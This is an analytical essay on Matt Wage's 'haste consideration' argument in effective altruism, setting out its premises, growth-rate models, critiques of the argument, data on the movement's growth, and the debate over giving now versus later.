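# The haste consideration: Matt Wage's argument that effort now is worth more than effort later

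## Wage's argument and what it assumes

The haste consideration is the argument that resources for improving the world, above all a person's working years, are worth far more if they come sooner, because early effort can bring in other people who then carry on the work. The name and the argument come from Matt Wage's *The haste consideration*, a short post published on 16 April 2012 on the blog of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The *EA Handbook*, an introductory collection, later included it. Nine years after the post, Ryan Carey reported in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that nobody in the effective altruism movement seemed to believe the argument any more.

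The movement is effective altruism, which the philosopher William MacAskill defines in *When should an effective altruist donate?* as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then acting on the answer. Wage came to it as a philosophy student at Princeton, where Peter Singer taught him. He graduated in 2012 with a prize for his thesis and a place at Oxford for postgraduate study. According to Kristof (2015) in *The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay*, he instead took a job at an arbitrage trading firm so that he could give more away, and in 2013 he donated over $100,000, roughly half his pre-tax income.

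80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Ben Todd founded in 2011, was known for that choice. According to the EA Forum, the group heavily emphasized "earning to give" in its early years. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), published when the community had just over 40 people, MacAskill argued that a banker who earned over £6 million and gave away half could pay for several charity workers. He added that if an applicant turns down the charity job, someone else takes it and the good happens anyway, whereas the banker's donations would not otherwise exist. Wage's argument also relies on this idea of counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it.

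Donors disagreed over whether to give every year or to invest and give a larger sum later. Julia Wise's *Giving now vs. later* collects the posts from that debate and lists Wage's as one "on striking while the iron is hot". Seven weeks after Wage's post, Jeff Kaufman's *Metacharities* (2012) raised the question of whether to fund charities or the groups that recruit donors for them. Such recruiting is a form of movement building, which brings more people or resources to a cause. Direct work addresses the problem itself, for example by handing out bednets. Wage's post is about how a person should divide the next two years between movement building and direct work.

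### The two worlds

Wage asks the reader to compare two lives. In world (1) an altruist does nothing altruistic for two years and then spends the rest of life improving the world as much as possible. In world (2) the same person spends those two years persuading people, wins over one who is at least as effective, and never does anything altruistic again. Wage holds that world (2) is at least as good. The steps are these:

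1. Most people, if they are strategic about it, could persuade one person at least as effective as themselves within two years.
2. That person would otherwise have done nothing altruistic.
3. Being at least as effective, the recruit will do at least as much good from then on as the altruist would have done in world (1).
4. So two years of recruiting followed by nothing do at least as much good as two idle years followed by a lifetime of effort.

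The early retirement in world (2) is there to isolate what the two years are worth. World (2) is not meant as a plan, and a real altruist would recruit and then carry on working.

Wage reports that many people object to this. They ask how one recruit can match the altruist in world (1), who has decades left and might use them to recruit ten people. Wage answers that the recruit in world (2) is, by assumption, at least as good at improving the world as the altruist. He says it is therefore "true by definition" that if the altruist would have gone on to recruit ten people, the recruit will do something at least as good.

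The reply is valid, but it makes step 1 harder to satisfy. "At least as effective" now has to cover everything the altruist would have achieved later, including every later recruit and whatever they achieve. Finding somebody who will also recruit ten more people is much harder than finding somebody who only shares the altruist's outlook and will give as generously, and the two-year estimate has to hold for the harder task.

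Wage gives no evidence for the estimate, writing only that he thinks most people could do it. The nearest data come from *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, MacAskill's appeal for donations that November. 80,000 Hours was then gaining about one member a day, and a quarter of members reported that it had significantly changed their careers. Giving What We Can, MacAskill's sister organisation for people who pledge a tenth of their income, estimated that each dollar's worth of volunteer time had raised $8 in donations already made and $130 in donations still to come. On those figures, recruiting was cheap in 2012. But most of the estimated value was in pledged donations that had not yet been made, and one reader replied that it would be surprising if most of the recruits were still active five years later. Signing up as a member also falls short of matching the recruiter's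 contribution over a lifetime.

Step 2 is also an assumption, and Wage labels it as one. If the recruit would have come across the same ideas three years later and acted on them just as fully, the recruiter has added three years of effort, which is valuable but far less than a lifetime's worth. MacAskill's point about the charity job applies equally here, because a recruiter, like an aid worker, can do something that would have happened anyway.

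### Three claims in one post

Wage draws two lessons from the comparison and then gives career advice. He doesn't separate the three in the post, but they need different support.

One lesson is that recruiting is very valuable, which depends on little beyond steps 1 and 2. If two years of work can add a whole altruistic career that wouldn't otherwise have existed, few forms of direct work will be as valuable, whether those two years fall in 2012 or 2022.

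The other lesson is that time now is worth more than time later. Wage argues that if two years of recruiting match the whole of the altruist's remaining life, they must be worth more than any two-year stretch within it. This conclusion does not follow from the value of recruiting alone. Someone could think recruiting is the best thing anyone can do and see no reason to hurry, provided that the recruits will still be there to find in ten years and will be worth just as much. Wage's headline is broader, since it covers "resources" while the two worlds compare only one person's time. Extending the claim to money requires the further assumption that money can buy recruits.

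If a career would begin with years of study and "nothing altruistic", Wage counts that as "a major cost". This assumes that earlier effort is worth more and that students do nothing altruistic while they study. But students can recruit, and a university is a good place to do it. Even if they do nothing altruistic, the training may add more to what they can do afterwards than the delay takes away, which is the case for career capital. MacAskill finds it "perfectly obvious" that an 18-year-old who wants to do as much good as possible should go to a good university if they can, although this means investing four years before the impact begins.

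### The premise as a growth rate

Brian Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, restates Wage's premise as a rate of return. If it takes N years to create another person like oneself, the annual rate r satisfies

(1 + r)^N = 2.

With N = 2, r is the square root of 2 minus 1, or about 41% a year. The rate falls quickly as N rises, to about 15% if finding an equal takes five years and about 7% if it takes ten. MacAskill gives 7% as the real return on the S&P index of American shares over the past hundred years, so somebody who takes ten years does no better than an index fund. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on N, which Wage estimated in a single sentence.

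At 41% growth a year, one person becomes two after two years, then four, eight, sixteen and, at the end of year ten, 32. If the first person waits two years before starting, the count at year ten is 16, half as many. Total effort over the decade also falls by about half, from 62 person-years to 30. By the same arithmetic, someone who studies for four years and recruits no one in that time misses two doublings, so they would have to graduate four times as effective to break even.

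Peter Hurford applied the reasoning to money in *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*. His rule was to give now if the growth rate from giving exceeds the rate of return on investments, which he put at 3 to 5% after inflation. He supposed that $10,000 buys one new lifelong donor and that every donor gives $5,000 a year to recruiting. Somebody who invested $5,000 a year at 5% could buy 320 donors after seventy years. If donors instead spend the money on recruiting straight away, the group doubles every two years and has 17 billion members by year seventy. Hurford acknowledged that there are not that many people. He thought the true growth rate was still well above 5%, but he expected the returns to recruiting to fall before long.

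The doubling also assumes that everyone recruits full time, so nobody does any direct work. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this in a comment on the original post, which Tomasik preserves. Ord thought that a movement would not keep growing for long if people joined only to recruit others, and that an organisation would persuade far better if it spent a large part of its time, perhaps half, on direct work. If half of everyone's hours go to direct work and an hour of recruiting achieves no more than before, N rises from two years to four and growth drops to 19% a year. Ord thought the direct work would make recruiting more effective, so the real figure might lie somewhere in between.

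### Testing the stipulation

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Wage defends as a matter of definition. The test that follows is this report's own analysis and does not come from Wage or the early commentators.

Suppose an altruist, Ann, has a forty-year career. In world (2), she persuades Bob by the end of year two and then stops. In world (1), she idles for two years. But if she could have found an equal in years one and two, she can presumably find one, Carol, in years three and four, and she still has thirty-six years to go after that. So the comparison is between Bob in world (2) and Carol plus thirty-six years of Ann's work in world (1).

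Suppose that a recruit is worth the same whenever he or she joins. Bob and Carol then cancel out, and world (1) is better by thirty-six years of Ann's work. If Ann would go on to find ten people, the gap is far wider. Let V be the worth of a recruit, k the number of recruits in Ann's later life and d the good she does directly. Her later life is worth kV + d, so Wage needs V to be at least kV + d. If k is 1 or more and d is above zero, no finite value of V is large enough.

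Bob will find ten people too, as Wage answers, but so will Carol and each of their recruits. If arriving late doesn't reduce anyone's value, the chain never ends and the total value of both worlds is infinite, which gives no reason to prefer either.

The stipulation can hold only if later recruits are worth much less than earlier ones. Suppose that each two-year delay multiplies a recruit's worth by a fraction b. Ann's recruits in world (1), who arrive every two years from year four, are then worth bV, b²V, b³V and so on. If there are two of them, their total worth stays within V only if b is at most about 0.62. If there are ten, b can be at most slightly above one half. A recruit's worth then has to roughly halve with each two-year delay, which is the inverse of the 41% growth rate.

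Counting everyone's efforts at one fixed end date produces this decline. If the date is the end of year 22, Bob, who joined at the end of year two, has had time for ten doublings, so he and everyone recruited through him number 1,024. In world (1) Ann finds ten recruits, one every two years. The first has time for nine doublings and accounts for 512 people, the second for 256, and so on down to the tenth, who joins as the count takes place and accounts for one. Together they make 1,023, and Ann brings the total to 1,024, so ten recruits tie with one, as Wage said they would.

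Wage's reply to the objection can work, but only if there is an end date, which the post never mentions. A reader who accepts step 3 as a harmless definition has already accepted the haste consideration, which is that a two-year delay in finding one recruit loses as much value as the rest of the altruist's career would produce. Some causes may have an end date, and the usual candidate is the arrival of transformative AI. For a cause that will need people indefinitely, the case for hurrying needs a different argument.

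Writers on the timing of donations have reached a similar result. Paul Christiano argued in *giving now vs later* that the high returns poor people can earn on a gift are no reason to give sooner. The timing should depend on whether the total multiplier on the gift is shrinking faster than the gap between market returns and economic growth. MacAskill likewise treats the knock-on benefits of a donation as a fixed bonus that a later donor would also get. He makes one exception, for fundraising that creates like-minded donors who put some of their money into further fundraising. The returns then go to people who will reinvest them, so an early gift can grow faster than the stock market. Wage's recruits fit this exception because they share the recruiter's aims and recruit others. But MacAskill cautions that if the returns really are that good, other donors will want them too, and the room for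 more money may run out.

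## Whether early growth lasts

Wage's case for haste holds only if the number of altruists keeps doubling every two years. That growth has to stop eventually, and the value of a head start depends on when it stops and what happens afterwards.

The usual alternative to endless doubling is logistic growth, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a maximum. Tomasik gives a small example, with each number standing for the size of something (he uses wealth) in successive periods:

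1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, and then 50 in each of the fifteen periods that remain.

The numbers add up to 884. Starting the series one step ahead, at 2, moves every later number a period earlier and raises the total over the same 23 periods to 933, a gain of 5.5%. Someone who saw only the first few periods, when growth was nearly 100% per period, would have expected the head start to double the total.

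The gain is 49 because the faster series loses the 1 at the beginning and gains another 50 at the end, while everything in between is the same. The percentage gain therefore depends on how long the plateau lasts. Over the first five periods, the head start raises the total from 28 to 51, or 82%. Over the first eight it adds 37%, and over a hundred it adds 1%. Wage's claim that two years now can match the rest of a life holds only if the curve is still rising steeply at the end of the period counted.

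Tomasik thinks even the logistic curve is too optimistic, because most past social movements are extinct. Some won, like the campaign against slavery in developed countries. Others lost their influence, like opposition to interracial marriage in the United States, and Occupy Wall Street drew attention only briefly. A head start is worth less if a movement declines than if it plateaus. Suppose the series rose to 50 and then sank back to 1 by the last period. Starting a step ahead would remove a 1 from the beginning and add about the same at the end, so the movement would peak sooner but do about the same amount of work overall. Tomasik grants that a dead movement can have lasting effects, which makes it somewhat better for the movement to come early.

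Tomasik also applies the argument to the past. Suppose a movement in the 1970s was growing at 50% a year. The haste argument implies that a year of one activist's work in 1975 was worth 58 such years in 1985 and 191,751 in 2005. Tomasik doubts that one person in his parents' generation mattered as much as almost 200,000 people in his own. He makes a partial exception for Peter Singer, who helped to found the modern animal-rights movement, but presumes that it would have emerged without Singer, perhaps smaller or a few years later. The implausible figures come mostly from the assumed growth rate. A group of ten activists that grew at 50% a year for thirty years would have 1.9 million members, and few movements come close to that size.

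### The easiest recruits

Some of the first readers of Wage's post raised the same problem, in comments that Tomasik preserves. Zander Redwood called the assumption of exponential growth "ultra-optimistic". Redwood thought that the members of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can in 2012 were about the most enthusiastic people there were, and that as students at Oxford, Cambridge and the Ivy League they had some of the brightest futures. Redwood expected the easiest recruits to join in the next couple of years and returns to fall quickly after that.

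Toby Ord defended the recruiting but was more cautious about the hurry. A pyramid scheme pays each level out of the level below, and most members lose out because the population is finite. Ord pointed out that recruits to a movement pass no private benefit upwards. They work together, and if recruitment stops, the last to join can still do useful work. He compared the movement to Google, whose founders needed to spend some of their time hiring programmers, and then hiring people to do the hiring.

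Ord wrote that the haste part of the argument depends on how recruitment drops off. If only four people are interested, a recruiter might end up with the same four whether they start early or late. The same question applies to Redwood's easy recruits, who are no reason to hurry if they will still be there in two years.

### What one recruit adds

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, offers a way to quantify this. The model describes each person by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they see it or would see it if they knew more. People who score high on both make up the movement, and people who know a lot about it and dislike it become its opponents. Publicity raises awareness across the population, while advocacy reaches fewer people and improves their inclination.

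As awareness spreads, a movement settles into one of four states:

- It has enough people to do all the useful work, and members drift away, as after a fundraising drive. Cotton-Barratt keeps the word "saturation" for this case.
- It collapses because people turn against it or lose interest, as with Marxism.
- Almost everyone knows about it and only a fraction support it, as with abortion.
- Support becomes normal, as with ending the use of lead in consumer products.

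Cotton-Barratt ruled out the first state for effective altruism because the movement was unlikely to run out of good things to do, and thought lasting controversy was the most likely state. When Cotton-Barratt posted the paper on the EA Forum, a reader objected that growth could still level off once everyone who could be reached efficiently had joined. This is the kind of saturation that matters for Wage's argument.

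If the eventual size is fixed, recruiting only makes the movement reach it sooner. The benefit is then

(eventual size − current size) × time gained.

In Tomasik's series this is (50 − 1) × 1, which gives the 49. Cotton-Barratt considers a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and will level off at 100,000. Ten extra recruits put its growth a day ahead, which adds a day's work from 90,000 people, so each recruit is worth about 25 years of direct work. With a ceiling of 20,000 the figure is 2.5 years, and with a ceiling of 10 million it is 2,500 years. Promoting growth is therefore worth much more than direct work in a young movement that will become large. Direct work is usually worth more once most of the growth has happened, or if the movement was always going to stay small.

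These figures assume that a recruit brings forward every part of the process, including general awareness. Cotton-Barratt thinks that counting new members alone probably overstates the value, though by less than a factor of ten. The figures also assume that members cause the growth. If outside events cause it, an extra member today may change much less.

The same formula shows what hurrying is worth. Call the current size n, the eventual size K and the early growth rate r. A logistic movement gains rn(1 − n/K) people a year, so one extra recruit brings the curve forward by 1/[rn(1 − n/K)] years. Multiplying by K − n gives

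value of one recruit = K/(rn).

A higher ceiling raises the value of every recruit by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect how a recruit now compares with a recruit in two years. That depends only on how much the movement's size, n, grows in between. If it doubles, the later recruit is worth half as much. At Wage's 41% annual growth, a recruit now is worth 2.0 times as much as one in two years. At 25% growth the ratio is 1.56, and at 10% it is 1.21.

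So a ceiling does not remove the case for haste in recruiting, although Tomasik's 5.5% seems to imply that it nearly does. The loss from waiting depends on whether others recruit in the meantime. A founder who waits one period returns to a movement that is still as small as before, and loses 5.5% of everything it would have done. If others are already recruiting, the movement grows while the altruist waits, and one more member then speeds up its growth less. Most of Wage's readers in 2012 were in this second position.

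The formula stops working if recruiting changes the movement's eventual size. Cotton-Barratt imagines a stunt that brings 300 people into a movement of 10,000 but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. At the current size, the movement gains 300 people and loses 100, but if it would otherwise have grown to a million members, it loses 10,000. If the count includes the twenty years after growth levels off, the stunt prevents more than twice as much direct work as it creates. Fast recruiting that puts people off can therefore be worse than slow recruiting.

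In a November 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added a consideration missing from the paper, that doubling a movement's membership may fall well short of doubling its value. Larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, and work within an area has diminishing returns. People also differ in how much they can contribute. For some problems, the best movement might be quite small, with nearly everyone who is very well placed to help and few others.

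### The record since 2010

Ryan Carey's *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* puts the movement's growth at over 50% a year around 2010 and around 10% a year in 2018–2020. At those rates, the value of a two-year head start fell from a factor of 2.25 to 1.21. Carey took the slowdown as confirmation that growth levels off once ideas have reached the people susceptible to them.

Peter Hurford collected growth statistics in *Is EA growing?* (2019). Membership of the main Facebook group shows the slowdown most clearly. A reader estimated the figures up to 2017 from archived pages, and the last two are Hurford's.

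| Start of year | Members | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,905 | 138% |
| 2015 | 4,535 | 90% |
| 2016 | 8,610 | 39% |
| 2017 | 11,983 | 20% |
| 2018 | 14,398 | 6% |
| 2019 | 15,294 | |

Joining a Facebook group takes one click, and Hurford's other measures of growth were more mixed. Fewer people were searching for effective altruism, but most measures of donations and career changes were at their highest in 2017 or 2018. Hurford concluded that growth had mostly stopped accelerating and might plateau. *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* (2021) describes how interest peaked in 2017 and then fell to about its 2015 level.

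80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) estimates the number of active members at 7,400, with growth of 10–20% a year in 2018–2020 and faster growth before that. The estimate is very rough. Six calculations of the committed core's recent growth ranged from 0 to 30%, and there was a reasonable chance that membership had not grown in 2020. Even so, the total is far below what people expected in 2015. Cotton-Barratt had supposed a movement of 3,000 gaining ten people a day, which would have reached about 25,000 by mid-2021, though the two figures may not cover the same kind of member.

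The movement may not have run out of people to recruit. Around 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, the strategy shifted from reaching new people to getting those already interested into high-impact jobs. Groups also gave up mass marketing and Facebook advertising. One reader of *Is EA growing?* argued that nobody had found a limit on growth outside the movement's control, so it could choose to grow again. If so, the slowdown Carey described was partly a choice, which makes it weaker evidence that the movement had run out of recruits.

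But the advertising had some of the effects Redwood predicted. During a Facebook campaign in late 2016 and early 2017, subscriptions to the movement's newsletter roughly tripled, while the number of people opening it grew only by a factor of 1.5 to 2, because the new subscribers were less interested than the old ones.

Growth since then has been too uneven to fit a smooth curve. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The year before, 80,000 Hours had counted $46 billion as committed to effective altruism, $16.5 billion of it held by FTX's founders. Angelina Li's *Estimating EA growth rates* (2023) combined figures from 14 projects. Measures of deeper involvement, such as conference attendance and grant applications, had grown 61% in 2022, and Li projected 8% growth for 2023. She expected new pledges at Giving What We Can to fall by 44%.

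The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, reports that its programmes declined moderately for two years and then grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. The number of people who engaged repeatedly rose from about 8,000 to 10,000. These figures cover only CEA's own programmes, which CEA was trying to grow. They are still evidence against the idea that the movement had reached its ceiling by 2020, since a saturated movement should not grow so readily with more effort.

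Pledges have grown more slowly. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports about 1,100 new lifetime pledges in 2025, which brought the total to 10,000. That is growth of roughly 12%, before subtracting anyone who quietly stopped giving. To reach its goal of a million pledgers by 2040, the organisation would need to grow by about 36% a year for fifteen years, which is close to Wage's rate.

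Recruiting has also become more expensive. Giving What We Can estimated that each dollar it spent in 2020–2022 produced $30 for effective charities. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* puts the figure at $7, up from $6 in the previous evaluation. The organisation blames the earlier fall on slower pledge growth and higher costs, including some one-off costs and the diminishing returns of spending on growth.

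Politics may now affect the ceiling. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom", and *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (AFP, 2026) reports accusations of cult-like behaviour. But *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), an article in Peter Singer's newsletter, cites majority support among people familiar with the movement's tenets. This looks like the lasting controversy Cotton-Barratt expected, in which winning goodwill may matter more than adding members quickly.

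### Whether recruits stay and follow

Growth rates describe the whole movement, whereas Wage's premise was about what one person can do in two years. Carey found that an individual's recruiting also becomes less effective over time. Best friends are the easiest to recruit, then other friends, then friends of friends, and recruiting gets harder after university. The people who did the most good with Carey, or because of him, included a couple of his best friends from high school and some members of a local group for readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality. His later attempts at recruiting seemed to achieve less than his direct work.

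Carey suggests that the best amount of recruiting may be one month of full-time work for some students and a year for others. The first recruit may therefore take much less time than Wage's two years and the third much more, so the doubling may not repeat. Students still have a small reason for haste, because that month of recruiting will be harder if they put it off until after graduation.

Recruits also drop out. Giving What We Can has donation data for only about 30% of its pledgers, and weak evidence that many of the others are not keeping the pledge. Its impact evaluation found that pledgers leave faster than it had estimated, although those who stay give more over time. It expects the average new pledger to donate about $100,000 over a lifetime and, after adjustments, attributes $15,000 of effective giving to its own work. Wage assumed that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing,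 which would credit the recruiter with the full amount.

Carey's remaining complaint is about people who stay but don't change their minds. The movement had told members that their role was to help answer a question, and had avoided tying them to particular actions, but their habits and attitudes became fixed anyway. When leaders moved on to what they thought were higher priorities, members complained that the new message did not represent them.

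A commenter called AGB replied that this is a reason to recruit. Suppose that in 2015 you can either spend a year working on cause P or spend it recruiting, which will yield two years of work from people as able as you. By 2020 you have moved to cause Q, which you consider ten times as valuable, and only 25% of your recruits have come with you. You get six months of work on Q instead of two years, but that is worth five years on P, so recruiting was five times as valuable as direct work, when you had expected it to be twice as valuable. Even if you leave out the recruits who stayed on P, as AGB did, recruiting is better as long as more than 5% follow you.

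Carey wrote that the reply had changed his model of the issue a lot, and noted that the complaint was not an objection to the haste consideration itself. He still thought the bonus was small, and concluded that recruiting was "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty". He argued that recruits update their views only a little, so people who join for one cause will mostly stay with it, and that a movement divided between old and new priorities has internal tensions. Recruiting also takes time the recruiter could have spent thinking, and hardens the recruiter's own ideas.

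AGB's example compares recruiting with direct work in the same year. The haste argument compares recruiting in 2015 with recruiting in 2020, and the numbers for that are less favourable. Of four people recruited in 2015, one now works on Q and three on P. If a year's work on P counts as 1 and a year's work on Q as 10, they produce 13 a year together, while four people recruited directly to Q in 2020 produce 40. Leaving aside the work done before 2020, the early group has to triple in size over the five years to match that, or grow by about 25% a year, assuming its own recruits divide in the same way. At 10% growth the early group produces 21 a year by 2020, and at Wage's 41% it produces 74.

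## Reasons to wait: money, knowledge and skills

Patient philanthropy is the view that donors should often invest now and spend later, when they have more money and knowledge. Two of its attractions are that invested money grows and that donors can redirect it as soon as another cause looks better, whereas people recruited for one cause may refuse to move to another.

### Money

Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford, thinks donors should consider waiting longer than a human lifetime to give (interviewed in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*). Invested at 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $131,500 after a century and $17 million after two.

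A larger sum does no more good if the cost of doing good has risen at the same pace. According to *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018), the question for a donor who expects to learn nothing is roughly whether the interest rate exceeds the rate at which a unit of good gets more expensive. If that cost rises by 3% a year, $131,500 in a century buys 6.8 times as much good as $1,000 buys now. If it rises by 6% a year, the $131,500 buys only 39% as much good as $1,000 buys now.

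Trammell expects interest to be the stronger factor because other people are impatient. The letters in his title stand for the rate of pure time preference, which is how much less someone cares about a benefit simply because it comes later. Most people have a positive rate, so they will pay extra to have money sooner. A donor who cares equally about all periods can collect that extra payment without giving up anything they value.

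Land leases show the effect. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so a buyer who can wait a century gets the land from then on for the remaining 10%. If the same ratio holds for a second century, ownership from year 200 onwards costs 1% of the full price.

Impatient funders also leave the future short of money. Suppose they will spend $100 million on a problem this decade and have nothing left for it in a hundred years. A patient donor with $1 million can add 1% to the present budget, or invest the money at 5% interest and have $131.5 million to spend on the problem a century later. Trammell applied this reasoning to COVID-19. He thought patient donors should keep their money because governments and impatient philanthropists were already willing to pay for a crisis whose damage would mostly fall within a few years. The advantage of waiting shrinks as patient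 donors supply a larger share of the funding.

War or confiscation could also destroy a fund, and later trustees could use it for their own purposes. If the chance of losing everything is 2% a year, the expected value of the original $1,000 after a century falls from $131,500 to about $17,400.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, argues against waiting to give to the global poor. First, a donor with $10 billion could give it to poor people now, and they could invest it themselves if they wanted. Bouchard doubts that they would choose to have a foundation hold it for them. Second, the cost of saving a life may grow faster than the investment. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. Invested at 7%, it becomes $8.68 trillion in a century, but if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life may cost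 $7.5 million. The donor would then save about 1.16 million people, 36% fewer.

By Bouchard's figures, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the investment grows, so by Trammell's rule the donor should give now. Bouchard grants that the result is highly sensitive to how fast poor countries grow. Trammell replied that his argument implies that some later date is probably better than today, not that the donor should wait a hundred years in particular, because people care less about their descendants than an impartial donor would. This reply answers the complaint about what the recipients prefer, since their descendants are recipients too. But the claim is much weaker than the figures for a century of compounding suggest, and a donor who accepts it still doesn't know how long to wait.

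### Recruiting as an investment

Although Wage argues for haste and Trammell for patience, both want resources to grow before anyone spends them on direct work. Wiblin noted when introducing the interview that if Trammell is right, movement building looks better than it did before. Wage and Trammell disagree about which investment grows faster and how long the growth lasts. Wage's recruiter gets a 41% annual return, compared with 5 to 7% for shares, but investors can put far more money into shares before returns fall.

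Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be a priority. Patient longtermists expect the decisive moments to come after this century, and urgent ones expect them within decades. Some patient longtermists had concluded that they should save. Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, thinks this is a mistake, because most of what longtermists call spending pays for research, careers, books and community-building, which he expects to bring in more money or more people later. He thinks longtermism's resources have grown far faster than the stock market over twenty years.

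So whether to give or save depends on the opportunities available. Improving voting systems or reducing corruption might return ten times the investment in twenty years, or about 12% a year. That would suit a patient donor who doesn't need the resources sooner. Someone wholly committed to the patient view might want the community to spend less overall, but still think the best use of one more dollar is to give it away. Cotton-Barratt tentatively favoured giving on both the patient and urgent views, but was slightly more sympathetic to saving on the urgent view, because it helps to have cash ready for a crisis.

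Max Daniel objected in the comments that a movement can outgrow the economy only for a limited time. Recruiting now would therefore just move that period of fast growth earlier, whereas waiting leaves more years to earn interest. Daniel then largely answered his own objection by pointing out that recruits who share the donor's aims can invest in stocks themselves once recruiting slows.

Suppose recruiting multiplies resources by 25% a year for ten years, whenever the ten years begin, and shares return 5% a year. A donor who recruits for ten years and then invests for forty ends up with 9.3 × 7.0, or about 66, times the original resources. A donor who invests for forty years and then recruits for ten ends up with the same amount, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A high return on recruiting is therefore no reason to hurry if it will still be available later. However, recruiting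 first puts more people to work in the intervening years, and it is the only option if the opportunity to recruit will disappear.

But recruiting first also means relying on the recruits for longer. If 5% of the recruited resources leave the movement each year once the fast growth ends, the donor who recruits first finishes with about 8 times the original amount instead of 66. Daniel would also value recruits less if they can't change direction. An AI safety researcher who would never move to climate change, even if it turned out to matter much more, is only partly an investment in the donor's wider goals.

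### A model with people and money

Sempere and Trammell (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, put both kinds of growth into one model. A movement has capital K and members L. It can save its capital or spend it on direct work or recruiting, and it can divide its members' time between direct work and recruiting. One version also lets members earn money to give and lets the movement hire outsiders. In simplified form, the yearly changes are

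K′ = rK + members' donations − spending on direct work − spending on recruiting

L′ = −dL + f(members' time spent recruiting, money spent recruiting).

Here r is the return on capital, d is the share of members who leave or die each year, and f is the number of new recruits. The parameter η measures how quickly the returns to direct work diminish. At η = 1, each doubling of direct work adds the same value. Labour productivity grows at rate γ. The discount rate δ covers any preference for sooner over later, plus the yearly risk of confiscation, drifting values or catastrophe.

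A movement counts as patient if

δ < r − γη.

With a 5% return, 2% productivity growth and η = 1, the limit is 3%. A movement with a 1% yearly risk of losing everything is patient, but one with a 4% risk is not, even if it cares about the future just as much.

In the long run, the patient movement's membership settles at a constant size while its spending keeps growing. Spending on recruiting and on direct work grow at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to one of them. Which one depends on whether money can more easily replace people in recruiting or in direct work.

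The constant size follows from an assumption about f. The movement loses members in proportion to its size, while recruiting has steeply diminishing returns that extra money can't overcome. Suppose 5% of members leave each year and the movement recruits 10√L people a year, where L is the number of members. At 10,000 members it gains 1,000 and loses 500. At 40,000 it gains 2,000 and loses 2,000, so it stops growing. If money could always buy another recruit, membership could keep rising with capital, as one commenter on the post explains.

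The same example shows why a movement's growth rate is a poor measure of the value of joining it early. At 2,500 members, it gains 500 people a year and loses 125, so it grows by 15%. But one extra member brings in only about 0.1 recruits a year and has a 5% chance of leaving, so the return on adding that member is 5%. Most of the 500 recruits would have joined anyway. Hurford and Wage both assume that one more recruiter would earn the average return on recruiting, which in this example makes recruiting look three times as good as shares when it is no better.

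Trammell also withdrew an argument for earning to give because of the model. In the interview he had said that the balance between money and people would fluctuate, so saved money would become scarce and valuable again. In the model, capital permanently outgrows membership. This supports Wage's emphasis on people over money, but not his case for haste. One commenter objected that donors and foundations can also drift away from a movement, taking their capital with them. The reply was that such losses act like a lower interest rate and make it more plausible that effective altruism is impatient.

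Sempere and Trammell treat all members as alike and leave out research that would make later work more efficient. They also leave out work that lowers δ, such as preventing a catastrophe, which could favour earlier spending.

### Knowledge and room to use it

In a 2018 post, Trammell gives learning more weight than interest. He thinks learning should "swamp all else" for nearly any effective altruist with roughly utilitarian aims, because nobody yet has a good way to forecast the long-run effects of an action. A donor two hundred years ago couldn't have known to hand out bednets against malaria, since medicine had not yet discovered germs.

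Tomasik calls this "returns on wisdom" and considers it the most important reason for young altruists to be patient. After years of study, he still revises his estimates of how much good an activity does by factors of 1.5, 3, 10 or 100, and sometimes reverses their sign. Even at Wage's rate of 41% a year, a tenfold improvement would justify waiting more than six years. An estimate that turns negative is a bigger problem for Wage's argument, because an early recruiter would have multiplied the number of people doing harm.

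However, a donor who waits for better knowledge relies on others to produce it. In *The best reason to give later*, Christiano points out that if everyone in effective altruism stopped giving, most of the learning would stop too. He recommended delaying direct help relative to research, and continuing to pay for the few activities that teach donors something. These include charity evaluation but mostly not bednet purchases.

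For waiting to make sense, knowledge also has to improve faster than good opportunities disappear. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper, he tentatively thinks that opportunities are getting worse, while donors are getting better at recognising the best ones through randomised trials and charity evaluators.

In 2013 donors had a more practical reason to wait. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, still held over $4 million from the previous year that it had not managed to spend on nets. An extra dollar given a year earlier would probably not have provided a net any sooner. A staff member at GiveWell, a charity evaluator, thought it made more sense to save money for later than to give it to the foundation then.

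The groups that recruited altruists could use little extra money either. Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and Effective Animal Activism needed to fill six or seven posts between them, probably for less than $200,000 in the first year, and hiring would take months. They wanted exceptional candidates, so most people would have gained nothing by rushing to apply. But this hiring bottleneck was a reason for somebody good at management or logistics to start early.

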